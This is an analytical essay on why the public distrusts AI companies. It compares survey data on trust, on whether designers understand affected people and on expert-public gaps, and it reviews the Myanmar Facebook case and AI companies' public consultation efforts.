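One explanation is that people in different countries expect different things from AI, and those who expect to gain from it have less reason to suspect the companies that sell it. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, draws on an Ipsos survey of 23,216 adults in 30 countries, conducted in March and April 2025. Respondents in China, Indonesia, Thailand and Singapore were more hopeful than those in North America and Europe about what AI would do for their own jobs and for the job market. In China, 78% thought AI would save them time, compared with 56% worldwide.

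This explanation does not fully account for Japan. According to Stanford HAI, more than 60% of Japanese respondents expect AI to create more jobs than it eliminates, but Japan's net trust in ChatGPT is only 21.0, slightly below Germany's.

Confidence in government fits the Japanese figures better. Only 32% of Japanese trust their government to regulate AI responsibly, just above the lowest figure, 31% in the United States. The share is 81% in Singapore and 76% in Indonesia. Across the 22 countries that appear in both these Ipsos figures and Morning Consult's, trust in one's own government on AI and net trust in ChatGPT have a correlation of about 0.68. People may worry less about a company when they think somebody competent is watching it. But a general readiness to trust, or to give pollsters agreeable answers, would produce the same correlation.

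People in some of these countries also have more experience of AI at work. In a survey of 48,340 people in 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, over 80% of employees in India, China and Nigeria said they used AI at work regularly, compared with about half in most North American and European countries. Between 85% and 90% of Indian employees said their organisation supported AI through strategy, training and rules. Employees whose company trains them may see AI as a route to promotion rather than the threat it may seem to those who hear about it mainly from the news.

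Part of the difference also comes from who answers. Online surveys in poorer countries reach younger, more urban and better-educated people, and in Nigeria the Melbourne sample was visibly unlike the population. According to the Melbourne study, the differences between countries remain after controlling for age and education. Those controls don't rule out sampling bias, because a Nigerian who joins an online panel may be unusually keen on technology even compared with other young graduates. Stanford HAI notes that measures of AI use across whole populations show the opposite pattern, with more use in richer countries.

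Not all Asian publics are at ease with AI. In India, nervousness about AI rose 14 points in a year, the sharpest rise of any country in the Ipsos survey. Worldwide, 48% of respondents in 2025 agreed that companies that use AI will protect people's personal data, about the same as in 2024.

### Whether technology is a special case

Americans view some industries much more favourably than others. Their distrust of AI companies therefore seems to be more than part of a general loss of confidence in institutions, which should affect industries more or less alike. YouGov's *Industry Evaluations*, a December 2024 survey of US citizens, covered 23 industries. Technology tied for third with higher education, with 59% giving a favourable answer. AI came seventeenth with 37%, just ahead of social media with 35%.

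People distrust social media and AI much more than the technology industry as a whole, so it is misleading to treat distrust of "tech" as a single attitude. The word "technology" probably makes people think of phones and laptops, which they chose and mostly like, and this may explain the difference.

Some other industries are disliked more than AI companies. News media and drug companies did slightly worse than AI in the same survey, and gambling and tobacco did far worse, both there and in Britain. Among the 198 brand categories that Morning Consult tracks, AI has the tenth highest average distrust. About 25.5% of the people who know an AI brand distrust it, compared with 32.2% for tobacco and 25.8% for hard seltzers (alcoholic fizzy water).

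The objection is stronger for recent changes. Democrats lost confidence in AI companies and in the federal government over the same 18 months, which looks more like a reaction to national politics than to anything the companies built. Young people's distrust is also partly general. Laughlin notes that Generation Z trusts consumer brands of all kinds less than older people do, although the gap is particularly wide for AI. The fall in technology's Edelman score since 2012 would be evidence of a problem specific to technology only if it were steeper than the fall for other industries over the same years.

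### How much depends on the question and the sponsor

Polls of the same public can find very different levels of trust. EY, a consultancy that advises companies on adopting AI, found that 43% of British respondents trusted companies that use AI-powered services, according to ITPro's *AI adoption is accelerating in the UK*. That is nearly three times Anthropic's figure for the United States. Here are the main results side by side.

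| Source | Whom the question was about | Trusted to do what | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gottfried and colleagues, February 2026 | US companies | Develop and use AI responsibly | 8% a great deal or quite a bit, 25% some, 59% not too much or none |
| Anthropic, late 2025 | AI companies | Make decisions about how AI is developed and used | 15% trust |
| Gallup, 2026 | Businesses | Use AI responsibly | 27% a lot or some |
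| Laughlin, May 2026 | AI companies | Use AI responsibly | Net trust of −14 |
| Laughlin, April 2026 | ChatGPT | Do the right thing | Net trust of +18 |
| ITPro, on EY's 2026 survey | Companies using AI-powered services (UK) | Not specified | 43% trust |

Some of the disagreement between polls comes from how they count trust. Gallup includes people with "some" trust among those who trust. If Pew did the same, its 8% would become 33%, close to Gallup's 27%. Other differences are real. Within a few weeks of each other, Morning Consult polls found that more Americans trusted ChatGPT than distrusted it, and that more distrusted "AI companies" than trusted them. People seem to view a product they know more favorably than the industry that makes it.

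The wording of a question can reverse how institutions rank on trust. Anthropic asked in the Public Record who should be trusted with decisions about AI, and AI companies scored lower than the federal government. Morning Consult asked 1,048 adults on 6 May 2026 who could be trusted to use AI responsibly, and the government's net trust was −28, compared with −14 for AI companies. These results are consistent, because a person can think that elected officials have more right to make decisions about AI but would use it less responsibly. The claim that AI companies are the least trusted institution in America is therefore true only for Anthropic's question.

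Sponsorship is a reason to read these polls with care, but it does not account for the low figures. Anthropic has an interest in being trusted, yet AI companies came last among the institutions in its survey. Anthropic might also gain from evidence that the public wants oversight, since it has proposed mandatory safety testing for the most advanced AI models and cites the survey in support. Edelman is a public relations firm and Morning Consult sells brand tracking, so both get more business when companies worry about trust. Pew has no comparable stake, and it also found that most people lacked confidence. Each sponsor asked a different question, so the effect of the sponsor cannot be separated from the effect of the wording.

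The choice of questions also limits which complaints a poll can record. Morning Consult showed respondents 16 criticisms of AI companies. A third agreed that the companies dismiss or downplay legitimate concerns about risk, and 31% agreed that they put profit ahead of the public good, which is almost word for word the complaint about motives. None of the 16 was that the companies don't understand the people who use their products, so respondents who believed this had no way to say so.

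## Polls on whether designers take account of people like the respondent

Few polls ask whether technology designers take account of people like the respondent. The closest ones suggest that many people in the United States and the United Kingdom feel left out, and that many others have no opinion. The pollsters' reports do not show whether the people who feel left out also distrust the companies.

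### Pew's question about six groups

In November 2021 and August 2024, Pew asked Americans how well "the people who design artificial intelligence computer programs" take into account the experiences and views of men, women, and White, Black, Hispanic and Asian adults. Respondents could answer "very well", "somewhat well", "not too well", "not at all well" or "not sure".

Pew Research Center put the question to 5,410 members of its standing panel and 1,013 AI experts for *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025). No register of AI experts exists, so Pew listed 8,377 people who seemed to live in the United States and had spoken or published at one of 21 AI conferences in 2023 and 2024. About 12% of them completed the survey. Very few replied at first, so Pew rewrote the invitation and added a $25 gift card.

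Of the experts who took part, 74% were men, 5% were Hispanic and 2% were Black. Two-thirds worked at universities and 21% at private companies, so most were judging designers at firms they did not work for. Pew had no reliable figures for the field as a whole and could not weight the answers. The results therefore represent only the experts who replied.

The table gives the results from Pew Research Center (2025). "Well" combines "very well" and "somewhat well", and "not well" combines the two negative answers. Most of the totals are sums of rounded figures, so they may be off by a percentage point.

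| Group | Public 2021: well | Public 2024: well | Public 2024: not well | Public 2024: not sure | Experts 2024: well |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 51% | 42% | 20% | 37% | 75% |
| Women | 36% | 27% | 35% | 38% | 44% |
| White adults | 48% | 41% | 20% | 39% | 73% |
| Asian adults | 33% | 25% | 30% | 44% | 50% |
| Black adults | 25% | 19% | 38% | 42% | 27% |
| Hispanic adults | 23% | 17% | 39% | 44% | 25% |

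Between 2021 and 2024, the share of the public who thought designers did well at taking account of a group fell by 6 to 9 points for every group, and the share who thought they did badly rose by about as much. The fall was as steep for men as for women, and slightly steeper for White adults than for Black adults. If Americans had been learning how designers treat particular groups, for instance from stories about facial recognition that fails on darker skin, the fall should have been steeper for those groups.

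This looks more like a general decline in opinion of AI. Over the same period, the share of Americans who felt more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% to 51%, although Pew worded that question slightly differently in 2021. People who dislike AI may simply rate its designers worse on whatever a pollster asks about. If so, the belief that designers ignore people would partly result from distrust.

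The share who were "not sure" hardly changed for any group, even though the share who had heard "a lot" about AI rose from 26% in December 2022 to 40% in August 2024. People had apparently heard much more about AI without learning much about who makes it.

### What the "not sure" answers hide

These percentages are easy to misread because about four in ten people are unsure. For example, 19% of Americans think AI designers take good account of Black adults, 38% think they do not, and most of the rest are unsure. Reporting only the 19% would be accurate, but readers could conclude that the other 81% think designers do not take good account of Black adults.

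The share among people with an opinion is:

19 ÷ (19 + 38) = 33%

Among the experts, 27% said designers did well by Black adults and 51% said they did not, so the same calculation gives:

27 ÷ (27 + 51) = 35%

In the original figures, the public looks more pessimistic than the experts (19% to 27%). There is almost no difference among people with an opinion, so the gap comes from the public's uncertainty rather than a harsher view of designers. Among White adults, however, the gap remains wide in the recalculated figures, at 67% for the public and 91% for the experts.

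Leaving out the unsure is reasonable when comparing how favourably two sets of people judge designers, but not when estimating how many people might distrust companies because of this belief. Someone with no opinion about whether designers take account of Black adults can hardly distrust a company for that reason. With the unsure included, no more than 39% of the public thought designers did badly at taking account of any one of the six groups, whereas 59% of the same respondents had little or no confidence in AI companies.

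### Judging on other people's behalf

Perceived understanding concerns people like the respondent, but most of Pew's respondents did not belong to most of the six groups they were asked about. The breakdown by sex is more useful because it shows how people answered about their own group. Only 22% of women thought designers took good account of women, while 33% of men thought so. Overall, 42% of respondents thought designers took good account of men, and men and women gave similar answers. Men were therefore about twice as likely as women to think that designers take good account of their own sex.

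The difference was larger among the experts, where 27% of women and 50% of men thought designers took women into account well. The overall figure of 44% is closer to the men's because men outnumbered women in the sample. With equal numbers of men and women, it would have been about 39%.

Pew limited the question to race, ethnicity and sex, partly for lack of space. The question therefore misses other reasons people may feel ignored, such as age, disability, class or where they live. A White man in a small Ohio town may believe that nobody in San Francisco has thought about his life. He will still appear satisfied in Pew's figures if he thinks designers take good account of men and White adults in general.

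The question also did not let the public say whether their complaint was about designers' knowledge or their motives. Pew held longer interviews with 30 of the experts, and one drew this distinction. In Pew Research Center's *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI*, this expert rejects the idea of a malicious programmer who builds racism into a model, and calls the bias "completely unintentional", a result of not knowing what is in the data.

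### Whether people feel represented

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* asks about the respondent directly. The institute, which studies how data and AI affect society, ran the survey with the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. They questioned 3,513 UK residents in October and November 2024, using a panel that the National Centre for Social Research had recruited at random. Of the panel members invited, 62% took part.

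The two institutes surveyed extra people with low incomes, people with few digital skills, and Black and Asian people, because an ordinary national sample contains too few of them to analyse separately. They then weighted the results to match the population.

Half of the respondents did not feel that current decisions about AI represented their views and values, 27% felt that they did, and 23% gave neither answer. Among those aged 65 to 74, 57% felt unrepresented, compared with 40% of those aged 18 to 24. This difference is probably real, but its size is uncertain because the sample included only 73 people in the younger group, and their figure could easily be wrong by 11 points in either direction.

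These "decisions" include those of ministers and regulators, so someone who dislikes the government's AI policy could feel unrepresented with no complaint about designers. People can also feel unrepresented because they have no say, even if those in charge understand them well.

Quinnipiac University asked Americans whether the people or organisations leading AI development "represent your interests". In April 2025, 5% said yes, 37% said no and 54% said they did not know enough to answer. By March 2026, the figures were 5%, 47% and 46%. People who made up their minds in between seem to have decided almost entirely against the companies. But a question about "interests" probably captures distrust of the companies' motives more than a belief that they do not understand people, because a respondent may think that Sam Altman understands her well but works for somebody else.

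In the American poll, younger people were more likely to feel unrepresented, the reverse of the British pattern. The share who said no was 52% in Generation Z, 43% among baby boomers and 19% among people born before 1946. Most of this difference reflects how many people in each generation had an opinion; in the oldest group, 76% said they did not know enough to say. Among those who answered yes or no, 87% to 95% of each generation said no.

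The same pattern appears with knowledge of AI. Of the people who said they knew a great deal about AI, 64% felt that its leaders did not represent them, compared with 29% of those who said they knew hardly anything. But the first group was also more likely to feel represented (9% against 1%). Knowing more about AI seems to go with having an opinion, usually an unfavourable one, which is hard to reconcile with the deficit model.

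### The fear of being treated as an average case

The British survey also asked about a concern closer to the complaint that technology companies do not understand the people they affect. For each of eight uses of AI, the two institutes gave people a list of possible concerns and let them choose as many as they liked. On assessing loan applications, 59% worried that AI would be less able than bank staff to take account of individual circumstances. On assessing claims for welfare benefits, 60% worried that AI would be less able to do this than welfare officers. This was the most common concern about loans and tied for the most common about welfare.

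Far fewer people worried that the AI would discriminate against some groups more than staff do (16% for loans and 14% for welfare), while 44% and 39% expected it to discriminate less. So these respondents were more afraid that a system would miss whatever was unusual about their own case than that it would mistreat people of their race or sex, which is the kind of neglect that Pew's question covers. A self-employed plasterer who earns most of his income in the summer might fear that a bank's software will assess him on three bad months alone. The Cumbrian farmers had much the same objection to the scientists' advice.

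There are two reasons to be cautious about this result. Only 24% of respondents had heard of AI that assesses loans, and 18% of AI that assesses welfare claims, so most were reacting to an idea rather than experience. They were also comparing machines with people, and the plasterer might prefer to explain himself to a person even if the bank's designers understood seasonal incomes.

### Whether people who feel ignored trust companies less

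One could test whether this belief goes with distrust by comparing the share of people who lack confidence in AI companies among those who think designers ignore people like them and those who think designers take people like them into account. Pew's report does not include this comparison. The data Pew has released would allow it, at least for the six groups, because the same 5,410 people answered both questions.

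The studies of Scotland and the European Union found a strong link between feeling understood and trust, but the other polls do not show whether one exists for technology companies either. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute analysed what predicts whether people think the benefits of AI outweigh their concerns. They included age, sex, income, education, ethnicity, digital skills and general views of technology, but not whether people felt represented. Quinnipiac does not report how answers about representation relate to trust.

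Comparing groups is a poor substitute, and the results are mixed. Women are less likely than men to think designers consider their own sex, and Pew found that 55% of women are more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 46% of men. That fits the idea that feeling ignored makes people wary.

Differences by race do not fit the idea that feeling ignored is a powerful cause of hostility. Americans think designers take more account of White adults than of any other racial or ethnic group, and Pew describes the differences of opinion between groups on this as mostly modest. If the idea were right, one would expect White adults to be the least concerned about AI. Yet 54% of them are more concerned than excited, compared with 47% of Black and Hispanic adults and 28% of English-speaking Asian adults. However, concern about AI is not the same as distrust of the companies.

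The British results suggest that opinions depend a lot on what the AI is for. 80% of Black respondents and 80% of Asian respondents thought chatbots such as ChatGPT were beneficial, compared with 63% of the whole public. But 57% of Black and 52% of Asian respondents were concerned about police use of facial recognition, compared with 39% of the public. People can evidently welcome one product and fear another because of what each might do to them, without having a general opinion of the people who design AI.

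The match is closer by political party. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of Democrats who told Quinnipiac that AI's leaders did not represent their interests rose from 37% to 54%, while the share of Republicans rose only from 29% to 35%. Democrats lost confidence in AI companies over roughly the same period. Feeling less represented may have made them more distrustful, distrust may have made them feel less represented, or politics may have caused both. Politics is probably not the only cause, because the share also rose among independents, from 43% to 54%.

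In April 2025, 19% of Americans who used AI tools very often thought that AI's leaders represented their interests, compared with 1% of those who never used the tools. Frequent users were also more likely to trust information from AI at least most of the time (43% to 11%). The two attitudes seem to go together, perhaps because people who like a product tend to think well of everything connected with it.

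### How it compares with other complaints

Pollsters ask far more often about the many other worries people have about technology. In YouGov's *Technology and Its Effects* (2026), a survey of 2,177 US citizens, each person rated 15 of 25 possible concerns. Misinformation ranked highest, with 63% very concerned, compared with 54% for personal privacy, 42% for corporate power, 30% for the job market and 26% for discrimination. The list did not include whether technology companies understand their users, so the survey can't show where that concern would have ranked.

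In Pew's 2024 survey, 78% of the public were extremely or very concerned about people using AI to impersonate others, 70% about the misuse of personal information and 56% about job losses. Bias in AI's decisions, the item closest to designers overlooking certain groups, ranked last of seven, at 55%. In Quinnipiac's later polls, the share of Americans who expect AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026.

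Axios' *Americans say large tech companies have too much power* reports on a YouGov poll of 1,275 adults in July 2026, in which 71% said that the big technology companies were too powerful and 90% were concerned about how large corporations collect and use their personal data. The Little Tech Association, which commissioned the poll, lobbies for smaller technology firms and would gain from restrictions on their larger rivals. But YouGov and Pew found similarly strong concern about data in their own surveys.

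Worry about privacy is almost the opposite of the complaint that technology companies do not understand people, although someone who fears that Google has a record of everywhere she has been this year might also think it has no idea what matters to her. These polls cannot show how many people hold both views, because the pollsters listed worries and did not ask people who distrust the companies for their reasons.

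Still, the polls limit how much distrust this belief could explain. Quinnipiac found that 47% feel AI's leaders do not represent them, the largest American figure for that view. A month earlier, Pew found that 59% had little or no confidence in AI companies. Even if all of the 47% were among the 59%, that would leave 12% of adults, or a fifth of those who lack confidence, who do not say they feel unrepresented. The real share must be larger unless the overlap is perfect, and some of the 47% are surely complaining about motives rather than a lack of understanding.

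The belief that technology companies do not understand the people they affect therefore plausibly causes some of the distrust, but it cannot explain all of it, and nothing in these polls suggests that it matters more than privacy, power or jobs. The strongest evidence for its importance concerns decisions about individuals, such as loans or benefit claims, where British respondents chose the neglect of individual circumstances as a concern more often than job losses or the sharing of their data.

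## Whether designers know the people their products affect

Many people think that technology designers take no account of people like them. Those who agree often point out that AI experts see AI very differently from the public, but designers can understand people they disagree with. For example, a campaign manager may predict a town's vote to within a point or two while disliking nearly everything its residents believe.

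The direct test of whether designers understand the people their products affect is to ask designers what those people think, ask the people themselves, and compare the answers. Researchers have done this with marketing managers and their customers. With AI, they have mostly compared designers' own views of the technology with those of the people it affects, which measures disagreement rather than understanding.

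### Where AI experts and the public disagree

In Pew Research Center's paired 2024 surveys, 56% of AI experts but only 17% of the American public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. The gap was even wider on how AI would affect people's work.

| | Public | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the United States | 17% | 56% |
| AI will have a positive effect on how people do their jobs | 23% | 73% |
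| AI will lead to fewer jobs | 64% | 39% |
| Extremely or very concerned about job losses | 56% | 25% |
| AI will benefit them personally | 24% | 76% |
| Extremely or very concerned about inaccurate information from AI | 66% | 70% |
| Want more control over AI's role in their own lives | 55% | 57% |
| Little or no confidence in companies to use AI responsibly | 59% | 55% |

Some of these questions are about the future, and the experts may be better at predicting it. They were not always optimistic. For example, 62% of the experts expected fewer jobs for truck drivers, compared with 33% of the public, perhaps because the experts knew more about driverless vehicles.

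The experts and the public also lead different lives, so both could be right about whether AI will benefit them personally. A machine-learning researcher whose salary has doubled has better prospects than a call-centre worker whose employer is testing a chatbot. The experts would misunderstand the public if they assumed everyone's prospects were like their own. Pew did not ask them to guess what other people expected, so its figures can't show whether they did.

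Experts and the public agree much more about who should control AI. Majorities of both groups worry more that the government will regulate AI too little than too much, and only about one in ten in either expects AI to be good for elections.

Experts' confidence that companies can be responsible with AI depends on where the experts work. Among those at universities, 60% had little or none, almost the same as the public, compared with 39% of those at private companies. Experts at companies may know something reassuring about their employers, or they may find it hard to think badly of them.

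More varied hiring would probably narrow the gap in optimism only a little. Among the experts, 63% of men and 36% of women expected AI to have a positive effect on the country. With equal numbers of men and women in the sample, the overall figure would have been about 50% instead of 56%, still far above the public's 17%.

### Training AI on other people's work

AI practitioners are also more likely than the public to think companies should be able to train models on publicly available data without explicit informed consent. In *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, Loakman and Lin (2026) surveyed 76 practitioners from academia and industry and 212 members of the public. Among practitioners, 31% were in favour, compared with 4% of the public.

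Loakman and Lin discuss this as a copyright issue, but the survey's wording did not mention it. The examples were social media posts, PDFs and YouTube videos, so respondents may have been thinking of the privacy of their own posts rather than the rights of novelists.

Most practitioners (64%) were against training without consent too, as were 90% of the public. The 31% in favour amounts to about 24 people. A statistic that Loakman and Lin report, the Mann-Whitney U, shows how much the two groups' answers overlap. Dividing it by the number of possible pairs of one practitioner and one member of the public gives the chance that the practitioner's answer is the more permissive, with ties counting as half:

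10,205 ÷ (76 × 212) = 0.63

This figure would be 0.5 if the groups had the same views. Practitioners and the public do differ, but they are not two opposed groups.

The sample is weak evidence of how common these views are. Loakman and Lin recruited through university email lists, social media, Reddit and a survey-exchange site, and asked participants to pass the survey on. People with strong feelings about AI are more likely to answer such a request. Most respondents were European, and 30% of the public group worked in technology. Both groups were more pessimistic than Pew's, with only 33% of practitioners and 10% of the public expecting AI's long-term effect on society to be good. The size of the gap between practitioners and the public is therefore uncertain, but practitioners were more favourable in both studies, even though the methods were very different.

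Loakman and Lin suggest that practitioners may have a conflict of interest, because easy access to data helps their research and careers. If so, this is closer to the complaint about motives than to the complaint about knowledge. A practitioner can know that illustrators object to companies training models on their drawings and still favour the practice.

### The politics of technology founders

Founders of technology companies have unusual political views, especially about workers. In *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites*, Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra (2019) drew a random sample of founders and chief executives from Crunchbase, a database of the technology industry. In February 2017 they asked 4,245 of them to take a survey, and 691 replied.

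The founders were liberal on most subjects. Three-quarters had supported Hillary Clinton, 82% wanted universal healthcare even if it meant higher taxes, and 83% supported higher taxes on incomes above a million dollars. But 82% thought it was too hard to fire workers, about 50 points more than among Democratic voters, and 74% wanted labour unions to have less influence, compared with 33% of Democratic voters. The founders were also more conservative than ordinary Republicans on regulation in general.

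Financial interest does not seem to fully explain these views. Broockman and colleagues also surveyed Stanford University students and found that computer science majors already held many of them, while biology majors did not. People who like markets and entrepreneurs may be drawn to the industry.

Of the founders surveyed, 70% opposed regulating Uber as strictly as taxis. An Uber driver could reasonably distrust founders who hold these views, as the theory of shared values would predict. But the study measured what founders want from government, not what they know about drivers. A founder who wants firing to be easier presumably realises that many employees do not. The study is also old, and most of its respondents ran companies far smaller than Google or Facebook.

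### Whether managers can predict what customers think

Hult, Morgeson and colleagues (2017) ran a better test of understanding in *Do Managers Know What Their Customers Think and Why?* They asked marketing and sales managers to answer a standard customer satisfaction survey as they believed their customers would, then compared the answers with those of about 250 real customers per company. The 97 companies included Google, Microsoft, Apple and Amazon, though most were in other industries.

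The managers slightly overestimated how satisfied customers were (8.08 on a ten-point scale, against an actual 7.77) and how likely they were to buy again (8.50 against 8.11). They judged customers' opinion of quality almost perfectly.

The managers' biggest mistake was about complaints. They estimated that about 9% of customers had complained in the past six months, when about 14% had. Managers who know roughly how happy the average customer is may still fail to notice the unhappy ones, who are probably the most likely to distrust the company.

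These managers should have been good at the task, because knowing customers was part of their job and Hult and colleagues kept only those who rated their own knowledge of customers at 8 or more out of 10. Engineers might do worse. But some managers may have known about the problems and preferred to flatter their employer. The data are from 2009 and 2010, and Hult and colleagues do not report technology companies separately.

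They also argue that misunderstanding customers makes them less satisfied. Customer satisfaction averaged 7.89 at the 15 companies with the most accurate managers and 7.43 at the 15 with the least accurate. This difference narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056), and some of it may be arithmetic. If all managers guess about 8, those with the least satisfied customers will be the least accurate.

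One reason managers misjudge customers is that they project their own tastes onto them, much as designers do when they take themselves as the typical user. *Managerial Empathy Facilitates Egocentric Predictions of Consumer Preferences* (2015), by Johannes Hattula and three colleagues, found in four studies with 480 experienced marketing managers that imagining the customer's point of view, the obvious remedy, made managers project their tastes more.

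Hattula explains how the experiments worked:

1. The managers said how much they personally liked something, such as a product or an advertisement.
2. Half of them described a typical consumer and imagined that person's reaction to it. The other half did not.
3. All of them predicted what consumers would want.

The managers who had imagined a consumer relied more on their own preferences. Hattula argues that this happens because managers are consumers too, so thinking about "the consumer" reminds them of what they like. In two of the studies, the managers also received market research, and the more empathetic they were, the less they used it. Warning managers about the bias reduced it.

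Later work by three of the same researchers is less encouraging about new technology. The American Marketing Association's *How Marketers Can Make Better Decisions by Avoiding the False Consensus Effect* reports that more than 70% of marketers project their preferences onto consumers. Many try to ignore their own tastes, which works when those tastes are clear but makes the projection stronger when they are vague, as they often are for a novel product. Reducing the bias can cut prediction errors by more than half.

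AI companies could easily test whether their own staff project in this way by asking them to predict the public's answers to Pew's questions before they see the results.

### Facebook in Myanmar

A company may know far less about people in another country than managers know about their customers. In Myanmar, soldiers and nationalists used Facebook for years to spread hatred of the Rohingya, a Muslim minority. From August 2017, the army's violence drove more than 700,000 Rohingya into Bangladesh. United Nations investigators later noted that for most users in Myanmar, Facebook was the internet, and called the company's response slow and ineffective.

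Facebook had few reviewers who could read what people in Myanmar were posting. Reuters reported in August 2018 that in early 2015 only two of the people reviewing posts for the company spoke Burmese. By mid-2018, a contractor in Malaysia had about 60 people reviewing posts from some 18 million users, and Facebook still had no employees in Myanmar. The site's translation tool did not make up for the shortage. When Reuters used it on a Burmese post that called for killing, the English version was a sentence about a rainbow.

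The complaint that Facebook did not understand the people it affected was therefore fair, but incomplete. According to Reuters, researchers and activists had been warning the company since 2013. Facebook may not have understood at first how people in Myanmar were using its product. After repeated warnings, its ignorance was at least partly a choice, because it could easily have afforded to hire more Burmese speakers. Mark Zuckerberg promised the US Senate dozens more in April 2018. That November, after an assessment it had commissioned, Facebook accepted that it had not done enough to prevent people from using the platform to incite violence.

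When a company could find out what is happening to people but does not bother, as with Facebook, critics can fairly say both that it did not know and that it did not care enough to find out. The catastrophe shows that a company can have millions of users in a country without understanding what they are saying to one another, though a single case can't show how often this happens.

### What companies learn from watching their users

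Technology companies can reasonably answer the charge that they don't know people by pointing out that they can see what people do. Loakman and Lin cite OpenAI's estimate that about 10% of the world's adults had used ChatGPT by 2025, far more people than any pollster could question. Records of use also include people who would never answer a survey.

People's behavior is often better evidence than what they say. Someone may tell a pollster that she reads long articles about foreign policy, when her phone shows that she mostly watches cooking videos. Companies can also run experiments, such as showing each of two versions of a page to a million people and keeping the version on which more people finish what they came to do. A company that works this way can check its managers' guesses against the results, so the managers don't need to be especially empathetic.

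This reply is strong when the complaint is that a product is confusing or slow, but it is weaker as a general defence, because decision-makers may not know what is in their company's data. Most of the companies that Hult and colleagues studied probably had plenty of data about their customers, since large firms commonly monitor satisfaction, yet their managers still missed nearly a third of the complaints. Hattula's empathetic managers had market research in front of them and neglected it.

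Usage records also leave out people's reasons. When Anthropic introduced Anthropic Interviewer, a version of Claude that conducts interviews, it said it needed to ask people directly how they felt about AI and what role they imagined for it in their future.

### How AI companies have consulted the public

AI companies have also asked people what they want. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that works on public participation in technology, let members of the public write rules for a chatbot. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes a growing consensus that developers should not decide alone how a language model behaves.

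According to Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023), about 1,000 American adults, roughly representative in age, gender, income and geography, used the online deliberation platform Polis to vote on proposed AI rules or add their own. Axios' *Anthropic tests AI rules for the people, by the people* (2023) reports that the organisers turned the results into 75 principles and compared them with the 58 in Anthropic's existing constitution, the list it used to train Claude.

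Anthropic then trained one experimental model on the public's principles and another on its own. Maginative's *Anthropic Explores Democratizing AI Alignment Using Public Input* reports that the public's model showed less social bias, including on race, gender and disability, and did about as well on technical benchmarks. Anthropic did not adopt the public's constitution, but it later added a principle about respect for disability rights to the constitution of Claude 3, its 2024 family of models, and credited this research. The participants had some influence on a real product, but Anthropic decided how much. People outside the United States took no part, although many of them use Claude.

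For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank sets of four possible answers to prompts on sensitive subjects and explain their choices. OpenAI then had an AI model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, the document that sets out how OpenAI's models should behave. Participants agreed with the model's ranking about 80% of the time. Most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

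The 80% figure may overstate how well the Model Spec reflects people's preferences. OpenAI notes that it had already trained the ranking model on human preference data, so the model may have agreed with people partly because of that training rather than because of the Model Spec. OpenAI also chose the prompts, and all participants had to be able to read English.

OpenAI adopted some of the proposed changes, postponed others and rejected the rest. It had good reasons to be selective. For instance, a person who likes a persuasive political answer may not have considered what would happen if someone sent a million of them. But OpenAI did not show the final proposals to the participants, so it can't be sure it understood what they meant. The work seems to be continuing, as OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the company is investing in this kind of public feedback.

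The largest study is Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*. For one week in December 2025, Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude.ai account to talk to its AI interviewer, and 80,508 people in 159 countries took part, in 70 languages. The interviewer asked set questions about their hopes and fears, then followed up on the answers, and Claude sorted the results into categories. The most common hope, at 19%, was to do better or more meaningful work. The most common worries were that AI is unreliable (27%), that it will harm jobs and the economy (22%) and that people will lose their autonomy (22%). Overall, 67% viewed AI positively.

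The participants were active Claude users, who had presumably found it useful, and the interviewer asked about their hopes before their fears. The Next Web's *The largest AI survey ever reveals what humans actually want* notes that the company running the study also made the AI interviewer. Some people may hesitate to criticise AI to an AI. According to an Anthropic help page, the interviewer is not available in the company's commercial products, so people who use Claude only through their employer's account would not have been able to take part.

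Leaving out people who don't use AI probably makes a real difference. In Anthropic's Public Record survey, 54% of Americans who used AI at work every day worried that it would cause job losses, compared with 70% of those who did not use it at all. Anthropic describes the survey as the first time it had spoken to the general public. That description seems inconsistent with the 2023 exercise, though that exercise was far smaller and was about rules for a chatbot.

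Anthropic says the 81,000 interviews inform how it builds Claude and reinforced the importance of work it was already doing. It also planned a further study of whether Claude improves people's wellbeing over time. It did not name any feature or policy it had changed because of the interviews.

Neither company reports whether its consultations made anyone trust it more. The companies could have found out by asking participants how much they trusted them before and after, or by telling a random half of a wider sample about the consultations and comparing the two halves' trust. Most of the public never took part and may never hear of them, so consultation may well improve a model without improving its maker's reputation.

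The consultations also covered only a narrow part of what people want. Participants voted on how a chatbot should answer, but such votes cannot make companies legally liable for harm or make them put safety ahead of growth. Those were the most popular answers when Anthropic asked Americans in the Public Record what would best ensure that AI benefits humanity.

### Knowing what people do and knowing what they value

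The interviews show why companies need to ask people questions as well as watch what they do. Many people first told Anthropic's interviewer that they wanted to be more productive, then gave a different reason when it asked what this would allow them to do. One office worker in Colombia had used AI to finish work sooner and spent the time cooking with their mother. A company that relied on a record of that person's use would see only the office work, and might build a tool for getting through even more tasks in the evening.

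People also do things they regret. After a friendship became strained, a user in South Korea talked to Claude more because it seemed to understand. The user then lost the friend and called it "a stupid choice". In the company's records, this would look like a satisfied customer using the product increasingly often.

People may also use a product reluctantly. In the Public Record, 75% of Americans thought AI was at least as good as people at research, but even for the tasks at which they rated AI most capable, nearly half wanted no AI involvement in their own work. If some of them use it anyway, the AI company may mistake their use for enthusiasm.

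What people say they want is also imperfect evidence. They may tell an interviewer that they want more time with their families because it sounds better than wanting more money, and they can be wrong about what will make them happy. The best evidence would combine what people say with what they do, for example by asking them a month after they used a product whether they are glad of the time they spent on it. Anthropic's planned study of wellbeing is a step in this direction, though only among its own users.

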